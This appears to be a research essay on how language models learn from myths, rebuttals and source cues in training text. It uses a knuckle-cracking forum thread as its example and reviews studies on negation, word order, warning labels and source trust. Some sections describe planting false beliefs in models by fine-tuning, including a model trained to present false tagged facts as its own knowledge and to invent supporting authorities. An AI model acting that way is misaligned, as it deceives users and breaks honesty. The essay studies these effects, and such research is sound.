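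The test claims were new, so the models cannot have learned the verdicts on them from the training. The training may have taught the models to recognise how false claims tend to sound, as Raza and colleagues intended, or to express doubts they already had. It may also have made them reject more claims, whether true or false. Raza and colleagues list this as a risk but did not measure how often the models rejected true claims. The better TruthfulQA scores suggest that the models did not simply reject everything. Rejection rates also varied by subject. Models trained only on health claims rejected 84 percent of new health claims, but 62 percent of political ones and 69 percent of scientific ones.

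Comment threads show the habit less consistently than the fine-tuning data in these experiments, where every false claim had a correction attached. In the knuckle thread, more comments repeat the myth than reject it. A model trained on the thread would learn that either kind of comment may come next.

### Grades of rebuttal

Research on how people respond to corrections offers a way to rank rebuttals by content. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint, but they did so less often when the reports also suggested another cause by including evidence of arson. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, accordingly recommends stating the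 fact, mentioning the myth once, explaining why it misleads, and stating the fact again.

This suggests four grades of rebuttal. A flat denial only rejects the claim. A warning label marks a statement as false. A rebuttal with evidence gives a reason to reject the claim, and a replacement explanation gives the reader something else to believe. r_ortega's comment mixes the last two, but it can be rewritten to fit any one of the four grades alone.

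| Grade | The rebuttal rewritten | What it offers in the myth's place |
|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis." | Nothing |
| Warning label | "Myth: cracking your knuckles causes arthritis." | Nothing |
| Evidence | "Cracking your knuckles does not seem to cause arthritis. Among 215 people with hand X-rays, 18 percent of those with arthritis were crackers, against 23 percent of those without." | Figures that show no link |
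| Replacement explanation | "Cracking your knuckles makes a noise because of a gas bubble in the joint fluid. Arthritis of the hand becomes more likely with age and with a family history of it." | A cause for the noise and two risk factors for arthritis |

The warning label has a drawback for a model because it repeats the whole myth in its usual wording after the word "Myth" and a colon. If the word "Myth" has no effect on what the model learns, the label is one more repetition of the myth in its training data. The replacement explanation avoids this because it never puts knuckle cracking and arthritis in the same sentence.

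The replacement also gives a model another way to complete the myth's sentence, which a denial cannot do. Suppose six pages state that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and four deny it. None of the four contains a different ending for "Cracking your knuckles causes", so a frequency-matching model completes that prompt with "arthritis" every time. If the four pages instead stated that cracking your knuckles causes a popping noise, the myth's share of completions would fall to 60 percent. But knuckle cracking could cause both the noise and arthritis, so a writer would have to combine the replacement with a denial to change the model's answer when asked whether it causes arthritis.

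Models resemble people only up to a point. Johnson and Seifert's readers were trying to explain a fire, and learning that the closet was empty left them without a cause. A model in training only predicts tokens, so a replacement explanation helps it only by supplying other tokens to predict. A correction that mentions a myth is also less likely to strengthen it in people than the bookkeeping above might suggest for models. Lewandowsky and colleagues advise against withholding corrections for fear of this effect, so *a* seems to be small for human readers.

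### What models learn from "not"

The grades are based on the assumption that a model takes in the word "not", which early models often failed to do. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added "not" or a similar word to thousands of fill-in-the-blank sentences and compared how models completed each sentence with and without it. BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". On the largest group of facts, some 20,000, the bigger version of BERT gave the same top answer to both forms 45 percent of the time. A version of ELMo, an older model, did so 89 percent of the time.

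They then ran an experiment that bears more closely on what training on denials teaches, training a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language. Each sentence linked one of 200 subjects to one of 20 adjectives, such as "good" or "bad", with either "is" or "is not", and the two forms were equally common. For 70 percent of the subjects, the training data included both forms. For the rest it included only one, and the model had to infer the other, for instance that a subject that is good is not bad. The model got about 90 percent of the sentences from training right, but only about 20 percent of the new ones. When Kassner and Schütze fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it got all the new ones right.

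Kassner and Schütze suspect that models handled negation badly because negated sentences are rare in ordinary text. Rarity cannot explain the result with the artificial language, because half of its sentences were negative. But the model trained on it had no other text to learn the meaning of "not" from, and it was tiny by today's standards.

In another experiment, without negation, Kassner and Schütze put a wrong answer and a question mark in front of a sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can", and BERT answered "talk". When the added word was one that BERT already considered likely, it lost more than 60 percent of its correct answers on most sets of facts. Putting twenty neutral sentences between the added word and the test sentence reduced the effect but did not remove it. A wrong answer in the prompt was enough to mislead the model, and most rebuttals contain the wrong answer they are correcting.

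Newer models read negation much better. *NegNLI-BR* (2026), a Portuguese benchmark in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another, reports that many recent open models, including small ones, handle negation well. *How language models process negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies two mechanisms in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Parts of the attention system can suppress ideas related to the negated word. The models can also build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" directly favors liquids and solids, and they rely more on this second mechanism. However, models still struggle to spot invented content when a text is phrased negatively, according to *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim).

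The "not gas" example also suggests why some denials are less useful than others. Matter that is not a gas is probably a liquid or a solid, so the denial leaves few alternatives. But if knuckle cracking does not cause arthritis, it could still cause swelling, a weak grip or nothing at all.

All of this concerns text that models read, rather than text they are trained on. The only direct comparison of "is" and "is not" in training text seems to be a small side experiment by Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random strings as aliases and fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, on short definitions stating either that an alias is a certain person or that it is not, as in "qwe isn't Curie". They then asked the model naming questions, about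 who the alias stood for, and attribute questions, about such things as the country where the person had lived.

On naming questions, the model learned more from the "is" definitions than from the "isn't" definitions, so the negation had some effect during training. On attribute questions, the "is" definitions had no advantage. The model may have linked qwe to facts about Curie despite the "isn't", or it may have been unable to use either kind of definition for such questions, since this experiment gave it no practice in answering questions about aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the result in a footnote without scores, which leaves both explanations open. If the first is right, a model could deny the familiar sentence about knuckles and still advise the worried pianist to stop.

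Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main experiment supports the idea that some of the link between an alias and a name survives contradiction. For about a thousand people, the training set contained a definition of the alias and several questions whose answers contradicted it. If a definition said that abc was Socrates, the answers about abc did not fit Socrates. The model did slightly worse on new questions about these aliases than on questions about aliases with no definition, even though ignoring the false definitions would have suited its training better. The researchers attribute this to the alias and the name appearing side by side. The effect was small, and the texts contradicted the definitions without ever calling them false.

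### Text that carries its own warning

A warning label can also appear above a text that states the myth at length, as when a moderator pins a note to a page. Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the top of each of their synthetic documents, stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also added a summary of the false story and pointed out which parts were false. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the documents in the usual way.

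Both warnings weakened belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, which described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", worked no better. Yet the model easily identified the documents as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it whether they were trustworthy. Either it did not use this ability during training, or it did and absorbed the claims anyway.

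Token counts may help explain this. The short warning was about 20 tokens and the average document about 500, so roughly 96 percent of the text still asserted or supported the claim. The warning was also at the top, the best possible place, because there it can affect the prediction of every later token, and training could in theory associate the claim with it. A reply such as "That's a myth" comes too late to affect the prediction of the comment it answers.

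The results were similar in chat format. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations between a user and an assistant, with a warning at the start of either the user's question or the assistant's answer. Both placements weakened only the least plausible claims, and the warning in the user's question had a slightly larger effect.

Slocum and colleagues did prevent the false belief when they put the false story in the instructions at the top of each conversation, stated that it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instructions after training, the model no longer treated the claims as true. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened belief considerably but did not always prevent it. The researchers suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role it was playing, which left its usual answers unchanged. A simpler reason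 may also have contributed. With the whole story in the context, the model could predict the assistant's answers by copying from it, so training did less to store the claims in its weights. Copying cannot be the full explanation, because the longer document warning also summarised the story and had much less effect.

These experiments apply more to comments 1 and 2 than to comment 8. A short objection next to a confident claim probably does little to stop the model from learning the claim, especially one as plausible as the knuckle myth. But Slocum and colleagues never tested a text whose writer argues against the claim, as r_ortega does. Raza and colleagues also trained models on false claims with a label, but they rewarded the models for producing the correction, while Slocum and colleagues trained theirs to produce the false text.

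Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found that people also discount explicit warnings, which reduced the influence of misinformation but did not eliminate it. However, the people in the study knew they were supposed to use the warnings, and a model gets no such instruction in ordinary training.

Journals withdraw articles by publishing retraction notices, which serve as warning labels. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models wrongly classified the article as not retracted in 82 to 88 percent of cases. When they identified a retraction, they often gave wrong reasons for it. Thelwall concludes that models have little ability to tell retracted articles from valid ones without looking online.

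The result looks a little less bleak when compared with the control group of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. For these, the same kind of prompt produced only 28 false reports of a retraction, or 0.08 percent. The models thus reported a retraction more than a hundred times as often when there had been one. They had evidently learned something about which articles were retracted, but not enough to overcome a strong tendency to assume that an article stands. Knowing that an article was retracted is also different from rejecting its claims. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeats an invalidated scientific claim, though one example cannot show how common this is.

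A retraction notice is often on a separate page from the article, and copies and citations of the article circulate without it. In a forum thread, the correction is at least in the same document as the claim.

### Word order in a correction

Even a well-argued rebuttal may fail because of its word order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", each in 30 wordings. They always put the name first for some facts and the description first for others, then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

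| Order in training | Correct when the question had the same order | Correct when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description that had always followed a name in training, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and different training settings did not help. Training the model on other facts in both orders, which might have taught it that facts can be reversed, did not help either. However, models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

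GPT-4 had the same difficulty with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent. Berglund and colleagues suspect that web pages mention Tom Cruise's mother after his name far more often than before it.

In another test, they fine-tuned Llama models on instructions about how to answer particular questions. The models answered more than 80 percent of the test questions correctly when the instruction gave the question before the answer, but less than 7 percent when it gave the answer first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six orders of tag, alias and name in their definitions. Their model also did very badly when the alias came after the name, because all their questions began from the alias.

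By this standard, comment 8 has a flaw that a human reader would probably miss. Its central sentence is that 18 percent of "those with arthritis cracked their knuckles". Because arthritis comes first, training on this sentence makes a model more likely to mention knuckle cracking after arthritis, but people usually state the myth in the other order. Most people ask about knuckle cracking, and for them the comment has only an implied comparison of two percentages, with no direct statement that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis.

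A correction for people who ask about knuckle cracking should begin with knuckle cracking and end with the right answer. A correction for people who ask what causes arthritis should begin with arthritis and end with age and family history, as the rewritten replacement explanation does. r_ortega's sentence "Age and family history do raise the risk" is less useful for that question because it puts the causes first and leaves out the word "arthritis". Each correction probably needs to appear in both orders, since seeing other facts in both orders did not help Berglund's models reverse a fact they had seen in only one.

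Changes to training can reduce the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the words reversed but names left intact, which greatly improved reversed recall. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed only the fine-tuning data and raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions from almost zero to 50 percent.

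Word order may also matter less for popular myths than these figures suggest. Berglund and colleagues used facts that existed in only one order, whereas the web contains sentences about knuckles and arthritis in both orders. The gap also disappeared in a study by He and colleagues when both names in a pair were common. The effect is probably strongest for corrections that few people have written, where a careful writer might hope to make a difference.

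### Trading repetitions against quality

These experiments can't be used to work out how many repetitions of a myth one good refutation can offset. Raza and colleagues varied the share of corrected claims in the training text from 2 to 20 percent, but always used the same kind of correction. Slocum and colleagues compared several warnings but did not vary the number of times the myth was repeated. Churina and colleagues used mixtures of true and false text that contained no rebuttals.

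A suitable experiment would use invented claims about invented subjects, so that the model starts with no opinion. For each subject, the researchers would write two rival answers and choose at random which one is the myth. They would then vary three things:

- the number of times the training text repeats the myth (10, 100 or 1,000)
- the number of rebuttals (10, 100 or 1,000)
- the kind of rebuttal, which would be one of the four grades or, for comparison, a plain statement of the correct answer

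That makes 45 combinations. Three more, with no rebuttals, would show the effect of repetition alone. With 50 claims in each, the experiment would need 2,400 claims, which could all be mixed with ordinary web text in one training run. Every claim would need several wordings and both word orders. Because replacement explanations are longer than flat denials, a second run should equalise the number of tokens to separate the effect of quality from that of length.

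The tests would have to measure the verdict and the reply separately. A neutral question and an indirect one, like the pianist's, would measure the verdict. To measure the reply, the researchers would show the model a comment that states the myth and record the probability of an objection. They could also give it the beginning of the myth and see whether rebuttals had made the false ending more likely, which would give a value for *a*. For each grade, the result would be the number of repetitions of the myth that one rebuttal exactly offsets, leaving the two answers equally likely.

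The researchers could then repeat the run with the same sentences arranged as threads, so that each rebuttal follows the comment it rejects. If the exchange rate fell, the model would be using the comment to predict the rebuttal, and learning less about whether the comment is true.

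## How models learn which sources to trust

Comments differ in who wrote them and how carefully, and a count of repetitions and rebuttals doesn't capture these differences. If a source signal, such as a user name or correct spelling, predicts which statements the rest of the training text will support, a model can lower its loss by making more use of texts with that signal. Here, saying that a model *trusts* one source more than another means only that training on a statement changes the model's answers more when the statement comes from the first source. Ordinary training produces such differences, but most that researchers have measured are modest.

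### Tags that predict reliability

Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration in their main experiment. It used 4,000 famous people and six questions about each, such as what the person did and when they were born. In most of the training text, an alias replaced the person's name, and a separate document defined the alias. Each definition began with a tag of six random characters, so the tag had no meaning from pretraining. One tag appeared only before true definitions and another only before false ones. A definition counted as true if the answers about the alias matched the person the definition named.

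They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages.

| Stage | Tag | Definition | Questions about the alias in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | Yes, with answers that fit Cleopatra |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Yes, with answers that do not fit Socrates |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

After the second stage, the researchers asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition. On average over 20 runs, the model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The gap was small on attribute questions and larger on naming questions. Each run used new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people into groups.

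Nothing in the second stage rewarded this behavior. The stage contained no questions, so making more use of one tag's definitions could not lower the loss. The model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it drew less on the unreliable ones when it answered questions. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because it results from ordinary training, without any procedure designed to produce it.

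The distrust was only partial, since the false definitions in the first stage still lowered the model's accuracy slightly. In the second stage, the model did better on naming questions when the definitions had a tag it had never seen than when they had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot explain this result, which reversed when they trained on the data from both stages together. In the two-stage version, the model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than it learned to favor the reliable one. If so, a model trained this way on forum posts would trust an unknown user name no less than a reliable one.

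### When the signal is imperfect

These tags separated true from false more cleanly than any feature of a comment does, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave some false definitions the reliable tag and the same share of true definitions the unreliable tag. When each tag preceded true and false definitions equally often, it had no effect, and the model relied only on whether a definition agreed with its training questions. The tag's effect grew with its accuracy. At 95 percent accuracy, the tag outweighed direct evidence about the definitions. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false definitions.

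The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. This may be partly because larger models have learned more facts. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived cannot detect that an answer about "abc" doesn't fit him. The effect also appeared in three other families of language models and with questions about films and books. A weak version appeared in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and an image classifier showed it too. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one set-up, but all the data were artificial, and the researchers point out that nobody has reproduced it with the kind of data real models train on.

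Larger batches also weakened implicit meta-learning (a batch is the set of texts that a model processes before each update of its weights). The effect essentially disappeared when one batch held almost the whole dataset. This does not rule out the effect in pretraining, where developers use large batches but each contains a minute fraction of a web-sized collection. The experiment cannot show whether the effect depends on the size of a batch or on its fraction of the data.

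### Two explanations

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which are compatible. *Gradient alignment* concerns the updates themselves. A text's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how the loss on that text responds to small changes in the weights. Training on a definition moves the weights a small step, of size η, against the definition's gradient. The effect on a question is approximately

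change in the question's loss ≈ −η × (definition's gradient · question's gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The total is large and positive if training on either text would change the weights in similar ways. In that case, training on "bgn is Darwin" also makes "scientist" a more likely answer to the question of what bgn did. If the total is close to zero, the model learns the wording of the definition, but its answers hardly change.

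The researchers measured how closely the gradients of definitions and questions lined up for second-stage aliases, using a model trained only on the first stage. The match was closer for definitions with the reliable tag, so the first stage had already changed how later training on tagged text would affect the model. The reason is less clear. Earlier work had suggested that training in small batches favors weights at which different batches produce similar updates. Lining up true definitions with their questions does little harm to the model's answers, while lining up false ones would make them worse. The weaker effect in large batches fits this account, but those models also got worse at everything else, so the batch result is not strong evidence.

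*Selective retrieval* would happen when the model answers a question. The model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different places among its weights. During the first stage, it would learn to retrieve mainly from the places that hold reliable definitions, and new definitions would be stored in the same places as old ones with the same tag. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it answered a question about an alias. The classifier could not identify which tag the alias's definition had carried, so the model probably does not recall the tag and then use or ignore the definition accordingly. It could still retrieve only from the reliable places, and get noise if nothing is stored there.

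One can also describe the result as an inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis that would explain the answers in the training data. On a similar reading, the model learns that the tags mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find that reading insightful but doubt that it explains much, because no one would have predicted the result from it. A model could learn in the first stage what the tags meant and still not apply this to new definitions that no question tested.

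### Formal style and correct spelling

Experiments with random tags show that training can turn a meaningless tag into a signal about a source. Models also have preferences from pretraining when fine-tuning begins. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found this in *Formality is Favored* by giving a model conflicting biographies. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer, then made up a second, incompatible set of details for each person. Five texts in one style presented one version, and five in another style presented the other.

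They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on these texts and then compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of each version. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the first style's version got the higher probability, so 50 means no preference.

| Styles compared | Score of the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9 |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8 |
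| Newspaper and social media | 60.7 |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5 |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1 |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3 |
| Social media and novel | 50.2 |

The size of the preference varied between models. Pythia-6.9B chose newspapers over social media in 77.3 percent of comparisons but good spelling over poor in only 53.3 percent. Two Chinese models, tested on translated texts, scored between 57 and 60 percent on both. Larger Pythia models preferred newspapers more strongly.

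The results behind these averages vary considerably between attributes. LLaMA-2-7B favored newspapers over social media in 77.6 percent of comparisons about birth dates but only 52.5 percent of those about employers. It favored well-spelled texts in 74.5 percent of comparisons about birth dates and 48.1 percent of those about fields of study. If the model discounted a badly spelled text as a whole, it would probably discount every detail to a similar degree. Some texts may instead state the birth date in a way that is easier to learn. The model also learned faster from newspaper and scientific texts when no other text contradicted them, which could reflect either trust or plainer sentences. Li and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, that the model favored newspapers because the test statements resembled newspaper prose. It still favored newspapers over novels in 64.8 percent of comparisons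 when the test statements were in the style of a novel.

### Agreement with the rest of the text

Li and colleagues think that models favor features that signal agreement with most other data. Newspapers and scientific reports usually agree with other texts about the same subject, while novels often don't, so a model that has read enough of each could learn to take its facts from newspapers. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, so no model could have seen them before. Each biography from these newspapers began with "According to" and the newspaper's name.

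For some people in the training data, a paper from group A and a paper from group B gave conflicting accounts, and additional biographies with no named source agreed with one or the other. For other people, the data contained only the two conflicting articles. When the unattributed biographies supported both groups equally, the model had no preference between the papers. When most of them supported group A, the model also preferred group A's account of the people covered only by the two articles. This preference grew as the support became more one-sided. With nine texts supporting group A for every one supporting group B, the preference rose during training and levelled off at about the tenth pass through the data.

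The model could also learn a subtler signal in another version, where all the articles came from the same paper and only the volume number, below or above 1,000, showed which group they belonged to. The position of the paper's name mattered more. The model developed similar internal representations for papers in the same group when the name came at the start of each biography, but not when it came at the end. A name at the end, like a reply, comes too late to affect the model's predictions of the text above it, so a user name above a comment is a more useful source signal than a signature below it.

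The same method could undo the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference vanished when additional texts supported both styles equally, and reversed when they supported the novels by nine to one, so preferences from pretraining are evidently not fixed. Li and colleagues did not test whether pretraining created these preferences in the same way, because they could not afford to change the pretraining data.

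If their account is right, models learn to trust sources that agree with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. Suppose most of the training text is right about eight topics out of ten and wrong about the other two. A commenter who is right about all ten agrees with the majority on only eight, while one who always repeats the majority view agrees on all ten and would look like the better source. A model would therefore learn the two myths more readily from the second commenter. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread material such as conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could poison a model by providing support that seems consistent.

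### Labels on text worth storing

A source label can also help a model choose which texts to store. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on a mixture in which one-eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies and the rest from junk biographies. The junk described people from a pool of 100 million invented people, so large that the model seldom saw the same person twice. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of about 20. More exposures restored most of the lost capacity. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, capacity was lower by a factor of 3 with 300 exposures and by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000.

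Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special token at the start of every useful biography, without telling the model what the token meant. At 100 exposures, the loss of capacity shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 it disappeared. They suggest that a web address at the top of each document could have the same effect.

When the junk biographies repeatedly described only 1,000 people, however, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did without junk. A likely reason is that the model soon predicted the repetitive text almost perfectly, so further repetition hardly changed its weights.

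This experiment contained no false statements. The useful biographies differed from the junk only in that their facts came up again, so the label marked repetition, not accuracy. A forum whose members keep repeating the same myths would therefore look more useful than one full of correct answers to questions that nobody else asks.

### Famous names that made no difference

Slocum and colleagues tested whether credibility matters in synthetic document fine-tuning and mostly found no effect. They took their usual documents supporting a false claim and had a language model revise them in four ways. One revision replaced every invented person and institution with a real, respected one, another used believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility. None of these three changed how firmly the trained model held the claim.

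The fourth revision replaced technical language with everyday language, which lowered the model's belief in the claim on some tests. The drop was largest on a test that gave the model highly technical descriptions of the claim. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the drop might have come from the loss of detail rather than authority. Credibility, like realism, mattered much less than whether the documents were consistent and stated the claim plainly.

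These results seem to conflict with the experiments on tags and newspapers, but the conditions were very different, probably most importantly in whether accounts competed. LLaMA-2-7B was given five texts for each of two rival accounts, so a small preference could decide which one prevailed. Slocum and colleagues' standard set has 40,000 documents, all supporting the same claim. For a plausible claim, that much agreement may bring belief close to its limit regardless of which names the documents mention.

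The names were also weaker signals than the random tags, which stood at the start of each definition and, in the main experiment, separated true from false perfectly. A famous university's name in a document predicts much less, because people also cite famous universities to support false claims. A tag that was right half the time had no effect, and a university's name may not be much more reliable. The two sets of results on style are closer than they look, since everyday language lowered belief somewhat in one and did worse than formal language in the other. A fairer comparison would repeat the four revisions with 2,000 documents and add rival documents that support the true claim.

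### Sources in the prompt

All these experiments changed the model's weights, whereas a model that reads several sources in its prompt can compare them directly. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues placed their definitions directly above the questions, as in a prompt, the model used the definitions but showed no implicit meta-learning. Evidence about which sources a model trusts in its prompt therefore can't replace evidence about which sources it learns to trust in training.

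Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could overturn models' preference for government and newspaper sources. They presented each source's information as a table to remove differences in style, and measured how much the source names changed the probabilities of the competing answers. They then set a government source against social media accounts in three ways to separate the effect of repetition from that of the number of supporters.

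| Support for the social media answer | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 34 |
| One account, with the table shown twice | 30 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6 |

Seeing the text a second time affected the models far more than whether the second copy came from a new supporter. If this carries over to a pasted thread, gardenpath's repeated claim about knuckles would count for almost as much as a claim from someone new. Models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, so vote counts might sway them too. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. Telling the models to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small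 Google model, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent.

Models can also identify a source as poor and still use it. In *The SMeL Test*, models could identify which sources were more trustworthy but did not reliably act on this, even when instructed to ignore untrustworthy text. When an encyclopedia article and a Reddit-style post disagreed, Llama 3.3 70B failed to give the encyclopedia's answer 41 percent of the time, GPT-4o 28 percent, and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, 1.5 percent. Posts in the style of 4chan, an anonymous and unmoderated forum, misled the models less easily.

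Yet o3 did no better than the other models when it had only one relevant source and that source was bad. It repeated the source's content at least 99 percent of the time, although the prompt told it to abstain if unsure. A contradiction seems to help by giving the model something to compare, so even a poor rebuttal in a pasted thread may help. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

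Stating a source's reliability outright does not always help. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a predictor with a stated accuracy had picked a certain option. If the predictor is right with probability r and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, its choice should multiply the odds of the chosen option against any other by

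3r / (1 − r)

A hint that is right 25 percent of the time should leave the odds of the chosen option unchanged. At 5 percent accuracy it should multiply those odds by 0.16, and at zero it should rule the option out. Yet both models moved substantially towards the chosen option at 25 percent and even at zero. They also moved further at 1 percent than at 5 percent, which no sensible use of the number could explain. A label such as "this user is usually wrong" might therefore draw a model towards the comment it is meant to discredit.

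The closest prompt experiment to a comment thread is *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which uses a workplace message thread where four sources give conflicting estimates. It varies how one source presents its figure and how many of the other three agree with it. The measure of reliance on that source is

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's figure − average of the others)

The score is 0 if the model's answer matches the average of the others and 1 if it matches the source. If the source gives 40, the others average 20 and the model answers 25, the score is 0.25. This makes it possible to separate polish from popularity, which often occur together in real threads.

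### A tag that turns a prompt into knowledge

Training can also determine how much weight a model gives to information in its prompt. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) reports this in small networks trained on numerical prediction problems. Half of their training prompts included a description of the problem, and these descriptions were correct 90, 99 or 100 percent of the time, depending on the network. When the researchers changed the descriptions' reliability in testing, with nothing in the descriptions to show it, the networks still gave them about the weight they had deserved in training.

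Sutradhar and Roger used the same principle to make a language model accept false facts given in a tag. They trained it on documents that were each written on the assumption that the fact in the tag was true. They left the tag out of the loss, so the model learned only to predict the document from the fact. To keep the model from learning to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, they also included some true facts.

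The model presented new false facts as its own knowledge 86 percent of the time after training on 10,000 facts, and 65 percent of the time after training on only 100. In some answers, it invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the truth as outdated. When statements in the prompt carried the tag, words such as "false" almost disappeared from the readout of the model's internal activity. Without the tag, such words were more common but still rarer than in the original model, so training had also made the model slightly more credulous about untagged statements.

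This *prompt-conditioned belief* is weaker than a belief stored in the weights. When a user objected that reliable sources contradicted the claim, the model gave it up more often than models trained on documents about that one claim. The effect was also smaller for false facts from two public datasets than for the new facts, which came from the same generator as the training facts.

Some features of comment threads may work like this tag. Some question-and-answer sites mark one answer as accepted, and the comments below it tend to agree with it. A model could predict those comments better by treating the accepted answer as true. It might then do the same with an answer marked as accepted in a user's prompt. This is speculation, since the experiments used a tag that always described the following text correctly.

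### A careless correction and a polished myth

Suppose two people answer a question about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. One gives the correct answer in careless prose: "nah crackin ur knuckels dosnt cause artheritis, its just a gas buble." The other writes, "Habitual knuckle cracking wears away the cartilage in the finger joints and leads to arthritis in later life," which is polished but false.

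A model trained on equal numbers of comments like these, and on nothing else about knuckles, would probably favor the polished myth slightly. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that it would do so in about six comparisons out of ten. The advantage might be smaller for a claim about causes than for a birth date. It might also be larger, because the careless writer misspells the words that matter most. In Li and colleagues' example of bad spelling, the errors are in phrases such as "hiyer edukashun", and the facts are intact. A model splits "artheritis" into different tokens from "arthritis", so training on the misspelled correction may do little to change its predictions for the usual spelling.

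Agreement with the rest of the training text probably matters more than style. A nine-to-one majority of supporting texts was enough to make a model prefer novels to newspapers, so a model would probably believe a carelessly spelled correction over a polished myth if most other pages support the correction. If most pages repeat the myth, both the majority and the spelling count against the correction.

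A good record could make a model more likely to believe the careless writer, provided that the training text puts the user name before each comment. But Pythia-2.8B saw each tag on about a thousand definitions, and saw every definition 20 times, while few commenters write enough for a model to learn much about them individually. It might still learn about a group of writers with similar habits. A good record can also help a myth spread, since the model trained with a 95 percent accurate tag absorbed that source's false statements more than the unreliable source's true ones. A polished writer who is right about almost everything else may therefore spread the myth about knuckles most effectively.

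A model could weigh the two comments differently if a user pasted both into a prompt. Schuster and colleagues removed style from their tests, so their results do not show whether bad spelling would make a model trust the correction less. The results do suggest that pasting the myth twice would make a model more likely to accept it. But the tests used invented facts, whereas a model reading about knuckles can also check both comments against what it learned in training.

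## How models represent reliable and unreliable speakers

A model that has seen too little of a commenter's writing to judge their individual reliability may still be able to match them to a *persona*, a cluster of writers with shared style and beliefs that a model can infer from context and imitate. If accurate writers form such a cluster, a model could treat a comment as written by an accurate writer even if it has never seen the user name.

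### Writers who resemble each other

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, use this idea to explain how models can separate true from false claims when nobody labels the training text. They picture the web as the work of many sources, each with its own beliefs and style. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, are similar because both write formally and agree that COVID vaccines are safe. No source is right about everything, so a model can connect true statements about different subjects only if the writers who make them have something in common. It can then infer from the context which kind of writer it is imitating and continue the text as that writer would. The hypothesis predicts that this would fail if accurate writers shared no features.

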